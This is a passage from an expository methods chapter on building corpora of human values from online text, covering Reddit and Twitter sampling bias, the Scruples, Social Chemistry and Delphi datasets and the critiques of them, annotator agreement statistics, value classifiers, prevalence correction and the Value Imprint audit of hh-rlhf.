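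Users also differ from the population. In *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, Gottfried and Park (2025) surveyed 5,022 US adults and found that 26% used Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. About 40% of people with a college degree used it, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Reddit's users are also more likely to be young, male and Democratic. These figures count everyone who ever uses the site, including people who read but never post.

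For a product aimed at older people, the choice of platform matters a lot. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 45% visit Facebook daily and only 4% visit X, formerly Twitter. The date of collection also matters, because the mix of people who use a site can change within two years. In 2023, 26% of Democrats used X, compared with 20% of Republicans. By 2025, the figures were 19% for Democrats and 24% for Republicans.

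### How platforms affect moral language

People write differently when they have an audience, and platforms reward some kinds of writing more than others. In 2017, William Brady and co-authors analysed about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", and found that each additional one went with about 20% more retweets. A team that collects popular posts will therefore get a higher proportion of outrage than it would find across all posts.

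That figure is disputed. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested the same idea on several sets of tweets in 2021. They found that it predicted the spread of tweets no better than a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. This is a good reason not to use the 20% figure to correct a corpus. Other evidence still suggests that feedback affects what people write. Brady and other co-authors followed 7,331 Twitter users and reported in 2021 that those who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage later expressed more of it.

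A corpus mined for value labels may exaggerate how strongly people hold a value and how often it conflicts with others, because people rarely post about things that went well, such as a father's pill reminder that worked and satisfied everyone. How often a value appears in the corpus is therefore weak evidence of its priority, even if every label is correct.

### Missing text and machine-written text

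English dominates most large collections of web text. People in India, Nigeria and Ireland all post in English, often on forums where most members are American, so a team can't work out whose customs its corpus reflects just by counting the languages in it.

Some posts disappear before researchers see them, and researchers remove others. Lourie and colleagues discarded posts that were deleted, very short or written by a moderator. In a sample they checked by hand, 56% of posts and about 21% of comments needed to be removed. Most of that is surely no loss, but people also delete posts out of shame or because other users attacked them, and those posts may be about the values a team is looking for.

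Text written by AI is a newer problem. Zhen Sun and co-authors ran a detector over about 2.4 million posts and estimated that the AI-written share on the question-and-answer site Quora rose from 2% in January 2022 to 39% in October 2024. On Reddit it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, so the early figures are probably mostly false alarms, and Reddit's later figure is not far above them. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has edited or disguised. In 2025, the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without the members' knowledge, some in the voice of invented people.

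Hired annotators use AI as well. In a 2023 experiment, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, used a language model to write summaries. A team can avoid most AI-written text by using text from before November 2022, unless it needs recent opinions, as it does for attitudes to AI.

### How Reddit stories became moral data

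Two datasets show how many decisions it takes to turn a forum post into a moral label. Both draw on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters vote with abbreviations such as YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole").

For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues wrote software that finds these abbreviations and turns them into five labels: the author is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. They counted only direct replies to the post, to make the votes more independent. In one story, the author says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door on a salesperson before he can speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters sided with the author. The tally records their verdict but not whether they were thinking of privacy, honesty or everyone's time.

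In one part of the data, voters blamed the other person in 54% of votes and the author in 30%. These figures are weak evidence of how often people behave well, because the voters heard only the author's side.

The votes are also spread unevenly across stories, with an average of 19 per story but a median of eight. If eight votes split six to two, and the voters were a random sample of the forum, the share of the whole forum that agrees with the majority could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 93%. Lourie and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by training their classifier to predict a range of possible splits. This distinguishes an evenly split community from an uncertain prediction, whereas an ordinary classifier might give a label a probability of 0.5 in either case.

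For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) took only the titles of Reddit posts, about 62,000 from r/AmITheAsshole and a forum for confessions, and added 30,000 sentences from short everyday stories and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules of thumb that each item brought to mind, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. A typical rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then labelled the rules for attributes such as legality, cultural pressure and five of the moral foundations.

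In total, 137 workers wrote 292,000 rules, an average of about 2,100 each. Of these workers, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The rules therefore record the moral views of a small group of Americans about situations that Reddit users supplied. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule. In a test with 400 rules and 50 workers per rule, women, city dwellers and more educated workers tended to give higher estimates, though the differences were small.

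The instructions also affected the data. Forbes and colleagues told workers not to write a rule and then its opposite, because they wanted distinct ideas. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) later reported that many r/AmITheAsshole situations had few rules, and that most of these had rules on only one side. The researchers had to create the missing side by swapping judgment words for their opposites. Someone looking for disagreement in the dataset could easily mistake the one-sided rules for consensus.

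### Delphi

Delphi was an attempt to turn this material into a general-purpose model of moral judgment. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it online in October 2021 and later published the journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgments they compiled from existing datasets. A user could type a situation and get a short verdict such as "It's rude".

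The data was narrower than the 1.7 million figure suggests, because about 95% of the entries trace back to Social Chemistry. About 1.45 million come from its 292,000 rules, which the team reworded in several ways, for instance as questions or with the judgment reversed. Another 144,000 come from stories that other crowd workers had built around those rules.

On new examples from the same source, Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples to follow. Delphi could also take account of context, judging that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict what a particular group will say. A team could use such a model to extend a few thousand labels to a larger corpus, but these results don't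 show that the group was right or typical.

Some of the failures were errors of reasoning. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier paper on the system, reports that Delphi called practising the drums "okay" at 12:15pm and "rude" at 12:30pm, and accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay. Visitors soon got racist and sexist answers out of it, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

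Other failures are easier to trace to the sample. Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on sentences that paired 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases overall and in 6.1% of cases about social and economic status, where the rate was highest for poor and homeless people. When the sentence said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the denials may have described an unfair world.

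*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Delphi's answers mostly followed a liberal Western outlook, placing autonomy above community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The paper calls this an incomplete picture even of English-speaking North America. Delphi's answers changed with the wording of the questions, so the exact scores don't mean much, but the pattern is what one would expect from the workers' backgrounds.

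### From crowd opinion to verdict

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that better data would not have solved Delphi's problems. Delphi passes judgment when it answers "It's wrong", even though its makers presented it as a description of people's moral views. Averaging people's guesses about the weight of an ox works because the ox has a weight. But a majority can be wrong about morality, and Talat and colleagues cite the widespread hostility towards Roma people in parts of Europe. They call the method "tantamount to populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

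They also object that the data mixes different kinds of judgment. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice. This matters when making value labels, because a "bad" in the data may have nothing to do with a moral value.

In a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's makers replied to the first version of this critique. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions in many countries since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. They said they did not endorse using Delphi to make decisions. They answered the charge that a crowd's conflicting opinions can't yield a consistent ethics by arguing that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

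The survey comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports what share of people in each country gave each answer, so readers can see the minority answers. Delphi gave a single verdict with no percentages or countries, even though Scruples, two of whose three authors also worked on Delphi, had already shown that a model could predict how opinion divides. The point about philosophers is sound, but it doesn't help Delphi much, because its developers concede that Delphi doesn't do the reconciling.

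Jiang and colleagues make some concessions in the 2025 version. They now describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, and say its data comes mainly from educated, white crowd workers. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's moral judgments and later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. Following this idea, they tested a version that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules. It did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi alone on hard cases from the public website and 2 points worse on the Norm Bank.

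They still see an advantage in learning from examples, because it limits the influence of researchers' own values. But someone had to choose the ten rules, just as someone chose Reddit and the instructions to the workers. The researchers and their critics now agree that a label from such data should identify the people whose judgment it records. The broader problem of using what people think to decide what a system should do also applies to surveys and focus groups.

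### Consent

People who post publicly have not necessarily agreed to take part in research. In a survey of 268 Twitter users that Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published in 2018, most did not know that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask permission first. Their answers depended on the circumstances, such as the topic and whether the researchers would quote them. A team can rarely ask thousands of pseudonymous users for permission, but it can ask a forum's moderators, remove posts that users delete, and paraphrase posts, since anyone can find a verbatim quotation with a search engine.

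People on r/AmITheAsshole sometimes edit their story after reading the replies, so the votes no longer match the text. Lourie and colleagues therefore recovered the original wording from an automated account that copies each post into the comments. This was the right choice for accuracy, but it did not honour the changes some people had made to their own posts.

Online posts also describe people who never agreed to be included, such as the salesperson at the door and the father in a carer's post about missed tablets. Crowd workers do agree to a task, but Talat and colleagues note that they have no control over the judgments a model later makes from their answers. Delphi's team also took 78,131 queries from visitors, paid workers to correct the answers, and used the results to train an improved version.

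### Checks before mining

Before downloading any text, a team should write down whom the labels should represent and then compare that group with the people who write on the site. For the medicine reminder, a carers' forum is a reasonable source for what relatives worry about, but a bad one for how residents rank privacy against safety.

Checking a small sample takes an afternoon and can save months of work. The team should count authors as well as posts, remove duplicates, and see how much of the text the most active tenth of authors wrote. It should read a couple of hundred posts chosen at random, because a keyword search for "privacy" misses the resident who writes that her son "doesn't need to know everything". It should also look at the posts that the filters removed. If many of the deleted or discarded posts concern one subject, such as abuse by a carer, the team can't learn much about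 that subject from the corpus.

If the team knows something about the authors, it can adjust for who they are:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_g W_g\,p_g$$

Here *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of authors in group *g* who raise a value, and *W*<sub>g</sub> is that group's share of the population. Suppose 50% of authors with degrees mention privacy and 20% of the others do. If graduates are 60% of the authors but 35% of the population, the raw figure is 38% and the adjusted figure is about 31%. The adjustment assumes that people without degrees who post resemble those who don't post, which is often doubtful. Most forums also don't reveal their members' education.

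The most informative check is to survey the population the labels are meant to represent. Talat and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who uses such models to describe moral views should compare the results with those from established methods such as surveys and experiments. The team can ask people an open question about the product, then have them rate the values found in the corpus, and finally ask whether they ever post about such things. If people who post and people who don't give similar answers, the corpus is safer to use.

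The survey needs a good sample too. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put Reddit use among US adults at 45% in the summer of 2025, while Gottfried and Park's figure from the first half of that year was 26%. Verasight recruited part of its panel online, where Reddit users are presumably easier to find. Respondents to Gottfried and Park's survey were contacted by post and could answer on paper or by phone. A team that checks a Reddit corpus against an online panel may find close agreement because both overrepresent Reddit users.

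## Labelling text with a fixed list of values

Once a team has a suitable corpus, it can mark which values from a fixed list, such as Schwartz's, appear in each text. People usually label a sample by hand, a model labels the rest, and the team counts the labels. The counts can be badly wrong even when the people and the model both seem to label well, so a large part of the work is checking the results.

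### The codebook and the unit of text

The team starts by writing a codebook of definitions and rules for the annotators, the people or models that assign the labels. Each value needs a definition, examples that count and near misses that don't. For privacy in the medicine reminder, a near miss might be a post about a private hospital.

The codebook also has to cover texts about the lack of a value. One carer might write that only her father and his nurse can see his pill log, while another complains that her brother reads the log without asking. Under the instructions in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a model would mark privacy in both posts, because a value counts as present whether people attain it or go without it. Such labels show how often carers write about privacy, but not how often families respect it. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu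 and colleagues, 2026) also records whether the value is attained or lacking, and attaches each label to a person or organisation in the story. This would suit a carers' forum, where one post may describe both a father's wish for independence and his daughter's wish for safety.

Annotators also need to know whether they can mark more than one value. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 people labelled 1,000 Russian texts. Two people labelled each text, and each had to choose one main value from Schwartz's ten. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts. Each text also had a reference label that two language models had agreed on, and in 339 of the 376 disagreements, one of the annotators had chosen that label. Many of these disagreements were probably between two plausible values, and a codebook that allowed two labels would have let annotators record both.

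The unit of text can be a sentence, a post or a whole conversation. Annotators can label a sentence quickly but may not understand it without the rest of the post. In a long thread they will find almost every value. For debates, *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit between these extremes, pairing each reason a speaker gives with the claim it supports. For a forum, a sensible unit is the post together with the message it answers. The choice of unit affects the counts a lot. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a value, about 40% of ten-sentence posts will contain it.

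### Measuring agreement

At least two people should independently label the same texts before anyone labels the full sample. Suppose two annotators look for privacy in 100 posts. Each marks 10 posts, and 5 of these are the same.

| | B marks privacy | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks privacy | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 90 posts, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 10 posts at random would be expected to agree on 82, because both would leave 81 posts unmarked and both would mark one. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

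$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators. In the table, both annotators marked only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them marked.

Kappa can fall below zero when a value is very rare. For example, if two annotators each mark one post out of 100 and pick different ones, kappa is negative although raw agreement is 98%. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) warns of the same problem in rare categories. A team should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa for every value, because an average over 20 values can hide the few on which annotators hardly agreed.

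In published studies, agreement between people who label text for values ranges from almost perfect to almost none. *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reports a kappa of 0.92 between two researchers who marked which of eight values came up in 20 conversations. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people labelled 240 model-written texts and reached 0.81. For *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five people labelled 50 comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices on energy policy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for the topic of the comment and 0.014 for its values.

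The tasks were very different. Van der Veek's conversations came from a chatbot that had asked people to reflect on their values, so the values were easy to identify. The Dutch residents were writing about energy, and the annotators of their text had to choose from 54 values, which the researchers later grouped into 20. Labels with a result like 0.014 aren't ready to be used for training yet.

A team labelling text with a fixed list of values should look at the codebook first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling tasks of 14 political science studies with three human coders and 13 language models. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, the coders agreed more with one another and with the models.

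### Word dictionaries

For a long time, researchers usually labelled large amounts of text with a value dictionary, which lists words for each value. Software counts how many of a text's words are on each list and divides by the text's length. The Moral Foundations Dictionary works this way. In 2020, Vladimir Ponizovskiy and co-authors published a dictionary for Schwartz's values, based on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters.

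Anyone can check why a text got its score, and the method costs almost nothing. But the software would count "a safe bet" towards security, and it misses values that people express in words not on the list. Researchers have extended the lists automatically and used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. These methods catch more synonyms, but they don't help much when the situation described conveys the value and no single word does. A dictionary is still useful for a rough first search, as long as nobody assumes that the texts it misses express no values.

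### Trained classifiers

Most trained classifiers for values start from a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. Researchers adjust it to predict the human labels, then test it on texts it hasn't seen.

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, makes these models look better than they are, because most values are absent from most texts. Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the human labels that the model finds):

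$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EAVIT*, trained BERT to label arguments, its accuracy was 0.79 and its F1 only 0.41.

Two labelled datasets have shaped this work. ValueNet, which Liang Qiu and co-authors released in 2022, has about 21,000 short texts labelled with Schwartz's ten values. Zhu and colleagues trace the texts to Social Chemistry 101, which would mean they share that dataset's American slant. Wang and colleagues instead list a collection of dialogues as the source. The second dataset comes from ValueEval, a shared task in which teams train on the same data and the organisers score the results. The 2023 edition used about 9,300 arguments and 20 values, and the winning team combined several RoBERTa models to reach an F1 of 0.56.

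The 2024 edition moved to single sentences, about 74,000 of them in English, and scores were much lower. *Eric Fromm at Touché* (Mishra and Morren, 2024) reports that the BERT model the organisers supplied for comparison scored 0.24 overall. It scored 0.55 for concern for nature and zero for humility, independent thought and not upsetting others. If this model found no humility in a forum, that would not be evidence that humility was absent.

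In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried to improve on such results by having a model first identify one of Schwartz's broad groups, then a value within it. Using the groups as a strict filter didn't reliably help, presumably because a mistake at the first step rules out the right answer at the second. Combining the predictions of a few models helped more.

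### Prompted language models

A team can also give a large language model the definitions and a text, and ask which values appear. This needs no training data, though the team still needs human labels to test the results. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 0.52 on the 2023 arguments when it judged all 20 values at once. It tended to pick values from the beginning and end of the long list of definitions. When asked about one value at a time, the models too often labelled the value as present, though asking for reasoning first raised the score to 0.58.

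EAVIT combines a small model with a large one. Zhu and colleagues trained the small model on human labels, another model's short explanations of those labels, and about 8,000 artificial examples, many of them for rare values. The small model labels each text five times. The system accepts the values it names every time and rejects those it never names. The large model then decides only on the values named one to four times, an average of 3.3 out of 20, and its prompt defines only those values. The combination scored 0.69 and used less than a fifth as much text as a single full prompt.

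Li and colleagues gave the model definitions and had it look up similar examples that people had already labelled. Their system scored 0.82 on debate arguments, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o with a direct prompt. Its recall was 0.91 and its precision 0.74, so if these figures pool all the values, it assigned about 23% more labels than the human annotators did. That is a good reason not to use its raw counts, despite its high score.

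| Text and list | Trained model | Prompted model | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, 20 values (ValueEval 2023) | 0.56 (winner) | 0.58 (GPT-4o) | 0.69 (EAVIT) |
| Sentences, 19 values (ValueEval 2024) | 0.24 (BERT) | 0.25 (GPT-4o) | |
| Debate arguments, ten values | 0.25 (BERT) | 0.64 (GPT-4o) | 0.82 (Li and colleagues) |
| News, 54 values with direction | 0.55 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.47 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | |

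The F1 scores in this table are comparable only within a row. In the news row, Wang and colleagues trained a small open model on examples, which raised its score from 0.13 to 0.55, higher than that of every prompted model, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But people decided only about 9% of the labels in this dataset. Language models decided the rest, by agreeing with one another or by checking doubtful labels against the text. The small model may have learned to reproduce quirks of this labelling process as well as to recognise values in the news. The prompted models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

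Language models are more reliable at identifying which values a text contains than at judging how strong or important those values are. van der Veek compared the human coders with three models that run on an ordinary computer. The models agreed with the coders on which values a conversation contained, with kappas of at least 0.81, but did less well at ranking those values or rating their importance. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.48 between people's and a model's ratings of how strongly values came through in chatbot answers, based on 3,060 pairs of ratings.

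A model's judgments can also match one kind of reader's better than another's. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), two people from different cultural backgrounds and a model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the same 40 conversations. Gemini's agreement with one person was 0.67 (Krippendorff's alpha) and with the other 0.35. GPT-5.2's agreement with the two people was much lower overall. If the team had hired only the first person, it would have concluded that Gemini was a good substitute for human judgment.

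### Testing on realistic text

The test sample should have the same mix of texts as the corpus. Mishra and Morren tested their models on samples in which about half the sentences contained the value in question. GPT-3.5, given a few examples, scored 0.63 on these samples but only 0.23 on the competition's test set. They attributed the drop mainly to the test set's different mix of values and words.

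The mix of values in the test posts can by itself have a large effect on a classifier's F1 score. Suppose a classifier marks 80% of the posts that contain a value (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other posts unmarked (its specificity). If half of the posts contain the value, its F1 is 0.86. If only 5% do, its F1 is 0.58, because posts that could raise a false alarm now far outnumber posts that contain the value. A team that needs more examples of a rare value can search for training posts that contain it, but should draw the test posts at random.

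### Correcting the counts

The same classifier will also misreport how common the value is. Among 1,000 posts, 50 contain it, and the classifier marks 40 of them. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 950, which is 47.5 on average. It therefore reports the value in 87.5 posts, or 8.75%, when the true figure is 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests:

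$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0875 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.05$$

Here *q* is the share that the classifier reports. Comparisons between values need the correction too. The classifier would report 12.5% for a value that is really in 10% of posts, so that value would look only 1.4 times as common as one in 5% of posts, when it is really twice as common. The classifier would underestimate a value in half of all posts, reporting 42.5%.

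The estimated true share depends heavily on the specificity. A reported share of 8.75% means a true share of 2.4% if the specificity is 93%, and 7.5% if it is 97%. With 200 hand-labelled posts that lack the value, the margin of error on a specificity of 95% is about three percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. With 2,000 posts, it is about one point. The posts should come from the corpus being studied, because a model that produces few false positives on news articles may produce many on a carers' forum.

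The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels. In this example, more than half of the posts the classifier marked don't contain the value, so a designer who wants to quote or study them has to read them first.

### Value Imprint

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, used this procedure to find which values appear in data for training chatbots with RLHF. They built their own taxonomy by searching nine journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies for "human value". The search returned 2,326 different articles, and they judged 120 of them relevant to AI and accessible. They assigned each of the 120 one main value and grouped the results into seven categories. They say they focused mainly on Western values.

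Five researchers from one American university then labelled 6,501 entries from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, giving each entry a single value. Each entry is a conversation with two versions of the assistant's last answer, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. After several rounds of discussion, the five independently labelled the same 200 entries, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85.

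| Value | What it covers | Share of 6,501 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Facts for immediate, practical use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Learning for deeper understanding | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | Trustworthiness, obeying the law, avoiding harm | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | Tact, good manners, respect for other groups | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Compassion and emotional support | 6.1% |
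| Well-being and peace | Health, happiness, security | 5.9% |
| Justice and human and animal rights | Fairness, privacy, autonomy | 3.1% |

The audit also found harmful answers among those that raters had chosen. For example, when a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the assistant suggested changing the definition of a woman. This is the audit's most immediately useful result, because a developer can remove such answers before training.

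Obi and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on these labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and two other datasets. One was OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which has two answers to each question, and they used only the first answer. The other was a part of Alpaca GPT-4-LLM that has 52,002 instructions with GPT-4's answers, so it doesn't record anyone's choice between answers.

| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
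|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, chosen answers | 33.8% | 31.7% | 1.8% |
| hh-rlhf, rejected answers | 33.7% | 31.8% | 1.8% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.2% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.6% | 26.5% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the three datasets favour information over social and civic values, and that models trained on them may handle questions of justice or empathy badly. The two information categories lead by too much for classifier errors to explain, at least in hh-rlhf, where the hand labels also show the lead. The smaller figures are much less certain. They are raw classifier output, and the classifier's share for justice in hh-rlhf is little more than half of the 3.1% found by hand labelling. Either the classifier misses many cases or the hand-labelled sample wasn't typical. The classifier and the hand labels also disagree on which of the top two values ranks first.

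The almost identical figures for chosen and rejected answers are a more serious problem. RLHF trains a model on the difference between the two, and this audit finds almost none. Most of the labels seem to describe what the user asked for, which is the same in both versions. For example, a request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking, although it is also about health. The classifier was also limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) per entry. If it started from the beginning, as such models normally do, it often missed the last answer, which is the only part that differs.

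The audit therefore shows what people ask chatbots about better than it shows what raters rewarded. To find out what raters rewarded, annotators would have to read both answers and mark which value the chosen answer serves better than the rejected one. In the earlier example of a user who wants to hide a skipped tablet from the family, annotators could record that the rater picked the answer that protects privacy, at least when the two answers differ mainly in how well they protect it.

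### How differently people read the same post

Obi and colleagues used five annotators who worked together and had discussed many examples. In *Whose Values?*, presented at the ICWSM conference on social media, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a large group of strangers do the labelling. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 other Americans rate 30 posts each. After completing a short training and passing a test, the participants rated how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. In total they rated 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post.

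One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others, which is a reasonable reading even though the post doesn't mention humility.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the rank correlation between two people's rankings of the 19 values in the same post. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

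| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adapted to that person | 0.334 |

These figures understate how much people agree. If two people both find no value in a post, the researchers have to leave the post out, although the two agree perfectly. If each finds one value and they pick different ones, the correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. Epstein and colleagues say only the comparisons between rows are meaningful.

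The trained model's lead over "another person" is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model learned from averaged ratings, and averaging removes much of the randomness in one person's answers. In the study, the model agreed with people about as well as the average of eight or more raters did.

Raters differed most about caring, humility and dependability, and least about personal security. This may partly reflect how often each value came up, because raters who score a value zero on nearly every post can't differ much. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how much raters cared about the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Raters who all care a lot about safety may therefore find too much of it in a carers' forum.

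### Mistakes and different readings

Epstein and colleagues argue that these disagreements often have no single right answer, a view known as perspectivism. A careless team could use this view to excuse bad labels, and low agreement alone can't show whether people read a post differently or just guessed. Predicting a particular person's labels from their other answers gives better evidence, because those answers wouldn't help if the disagreements were only random mistakes.

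Giving a model information about each annotator does improve its predictions. Epstein and colleagues adapted their model using each person's answers to 25 questions, chosen because people in a pilot study had disagreed about them. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave a language model each annotator's descriptions of the sentiment, emotions, argument and topic of the same comment and of nine similar ones. Its average F1 for that person's value labels rose from 0.22 to about 0.35. Some of the disagreement is therefore consistent from one text to the next, though neither model predicted most of it, and the second study had only five annotators.

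A team can learn a lot by giving annotators the disputed posts again, without their first answers, and asking for a reason. For example, if a carer writes, "I put Mum's pill log in the family chat so everyone can relax," one annotator might mark caring and another a breach of privacy.

| Cause of the disagreement | How to recognise it | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The annotator changes the label on a second look, or also gets easy posts wrong | The corrected label, with the old one in a log |
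| A vague rule | Agreement rises once the team rewrites the rule | New labels for all affected posts, with the codebook version |
| Missing context | Annotators can't tell whether the mother agreed to it | Both labels and a note of what is missing |
| A different reading | Annotators keep their labels and give reasons that fit the codebook | Every label, with the reason and an anonymous code for the annotator |

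Annotators can't discuss every post in a large corpus. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests having several language models label the posts and sending people the ones the models disagree on. This saves a lot of time, but the team should also check some posts the models agree on, since models with similar training may make the same mistake.

Storing every annotator's label takes little space and preserves minority views, which can't be recovered from the majority label alone. The team can still calculate a majority label later. Information about the annotators, such as their age or whether they have cared for a parent, helps explain why their labels differ, but it can also reveal who they are. Epstein and colleagues removed identifying details from their data and decide case by case which researchers may use it.

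The team should report real disagreements between annotators in its results. If one annotator finds privacy in 6% of posts and another in 14%, and both can defend their labels, the team should give both figures and the rule on which the annotators differ. It can then ask residents whether they would mind having their pill log in the family chat.

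## Finding values in text without a fixed list

Annotators who work from a fixed list can't label a value that isn't on it. Suppose several residents write that they want to manage their own medication to avoid being a burden on their children. With Schwartz's ten values, an annotator would have to choose between self-direction and benevolence, and neither label would help a designer much with the reminder. A team can instead draw up its list from the text, either by having people read a selection of opinions and write down the values they find, or by having a language model name the values in hundreds of thousands of texts.

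### Early work on free text

Researchers tried to find values in text without a fixed list well before chatbots. For *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) collected data on the language, values and behaviour of 767 online workers, and found that the values in people's own words predicted behaviour better than questionnaire scores did. They then applied their findings to the status updates of about 130,000 Facebook users. The Facebook results need some caution because both the values and the behaviour come from what people chose to post. Someone who writes a lot about family, for example, will probably mention both valuing their family and spending the weekend with them.

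*Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values* (Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea, 2018) organises value words into a tree. Software grouped words with similar uses, and crowd workers then rearranged the groups so that broad values stood above narrow ones. Researchers can use the tree at the level of detail that suits their text. But it is still a general list, and a team designing one product needs something narrower.

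### Values for a single setting

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding context-specific values, which apply in a particular setting and are defined for it. On social media, for example, privacy applies and can mean control over who collects and shares one's information, but physical health usually doesn't apply. In a debate about energy policy, officials could ask residents to weigh landscape preservation against energy independence, instead of security against self-direction. The researchers expect people to find the more specific question easier to answer, which seems likely, though their experiments didn't test it directly.

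Axies starts from a set of opinions on one subject. The experiments used reasons that Dutch citizens had given in participatory value evaluations, which are consultations where people choose between policies within fixed limits. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona."

### How the software chooses what people read

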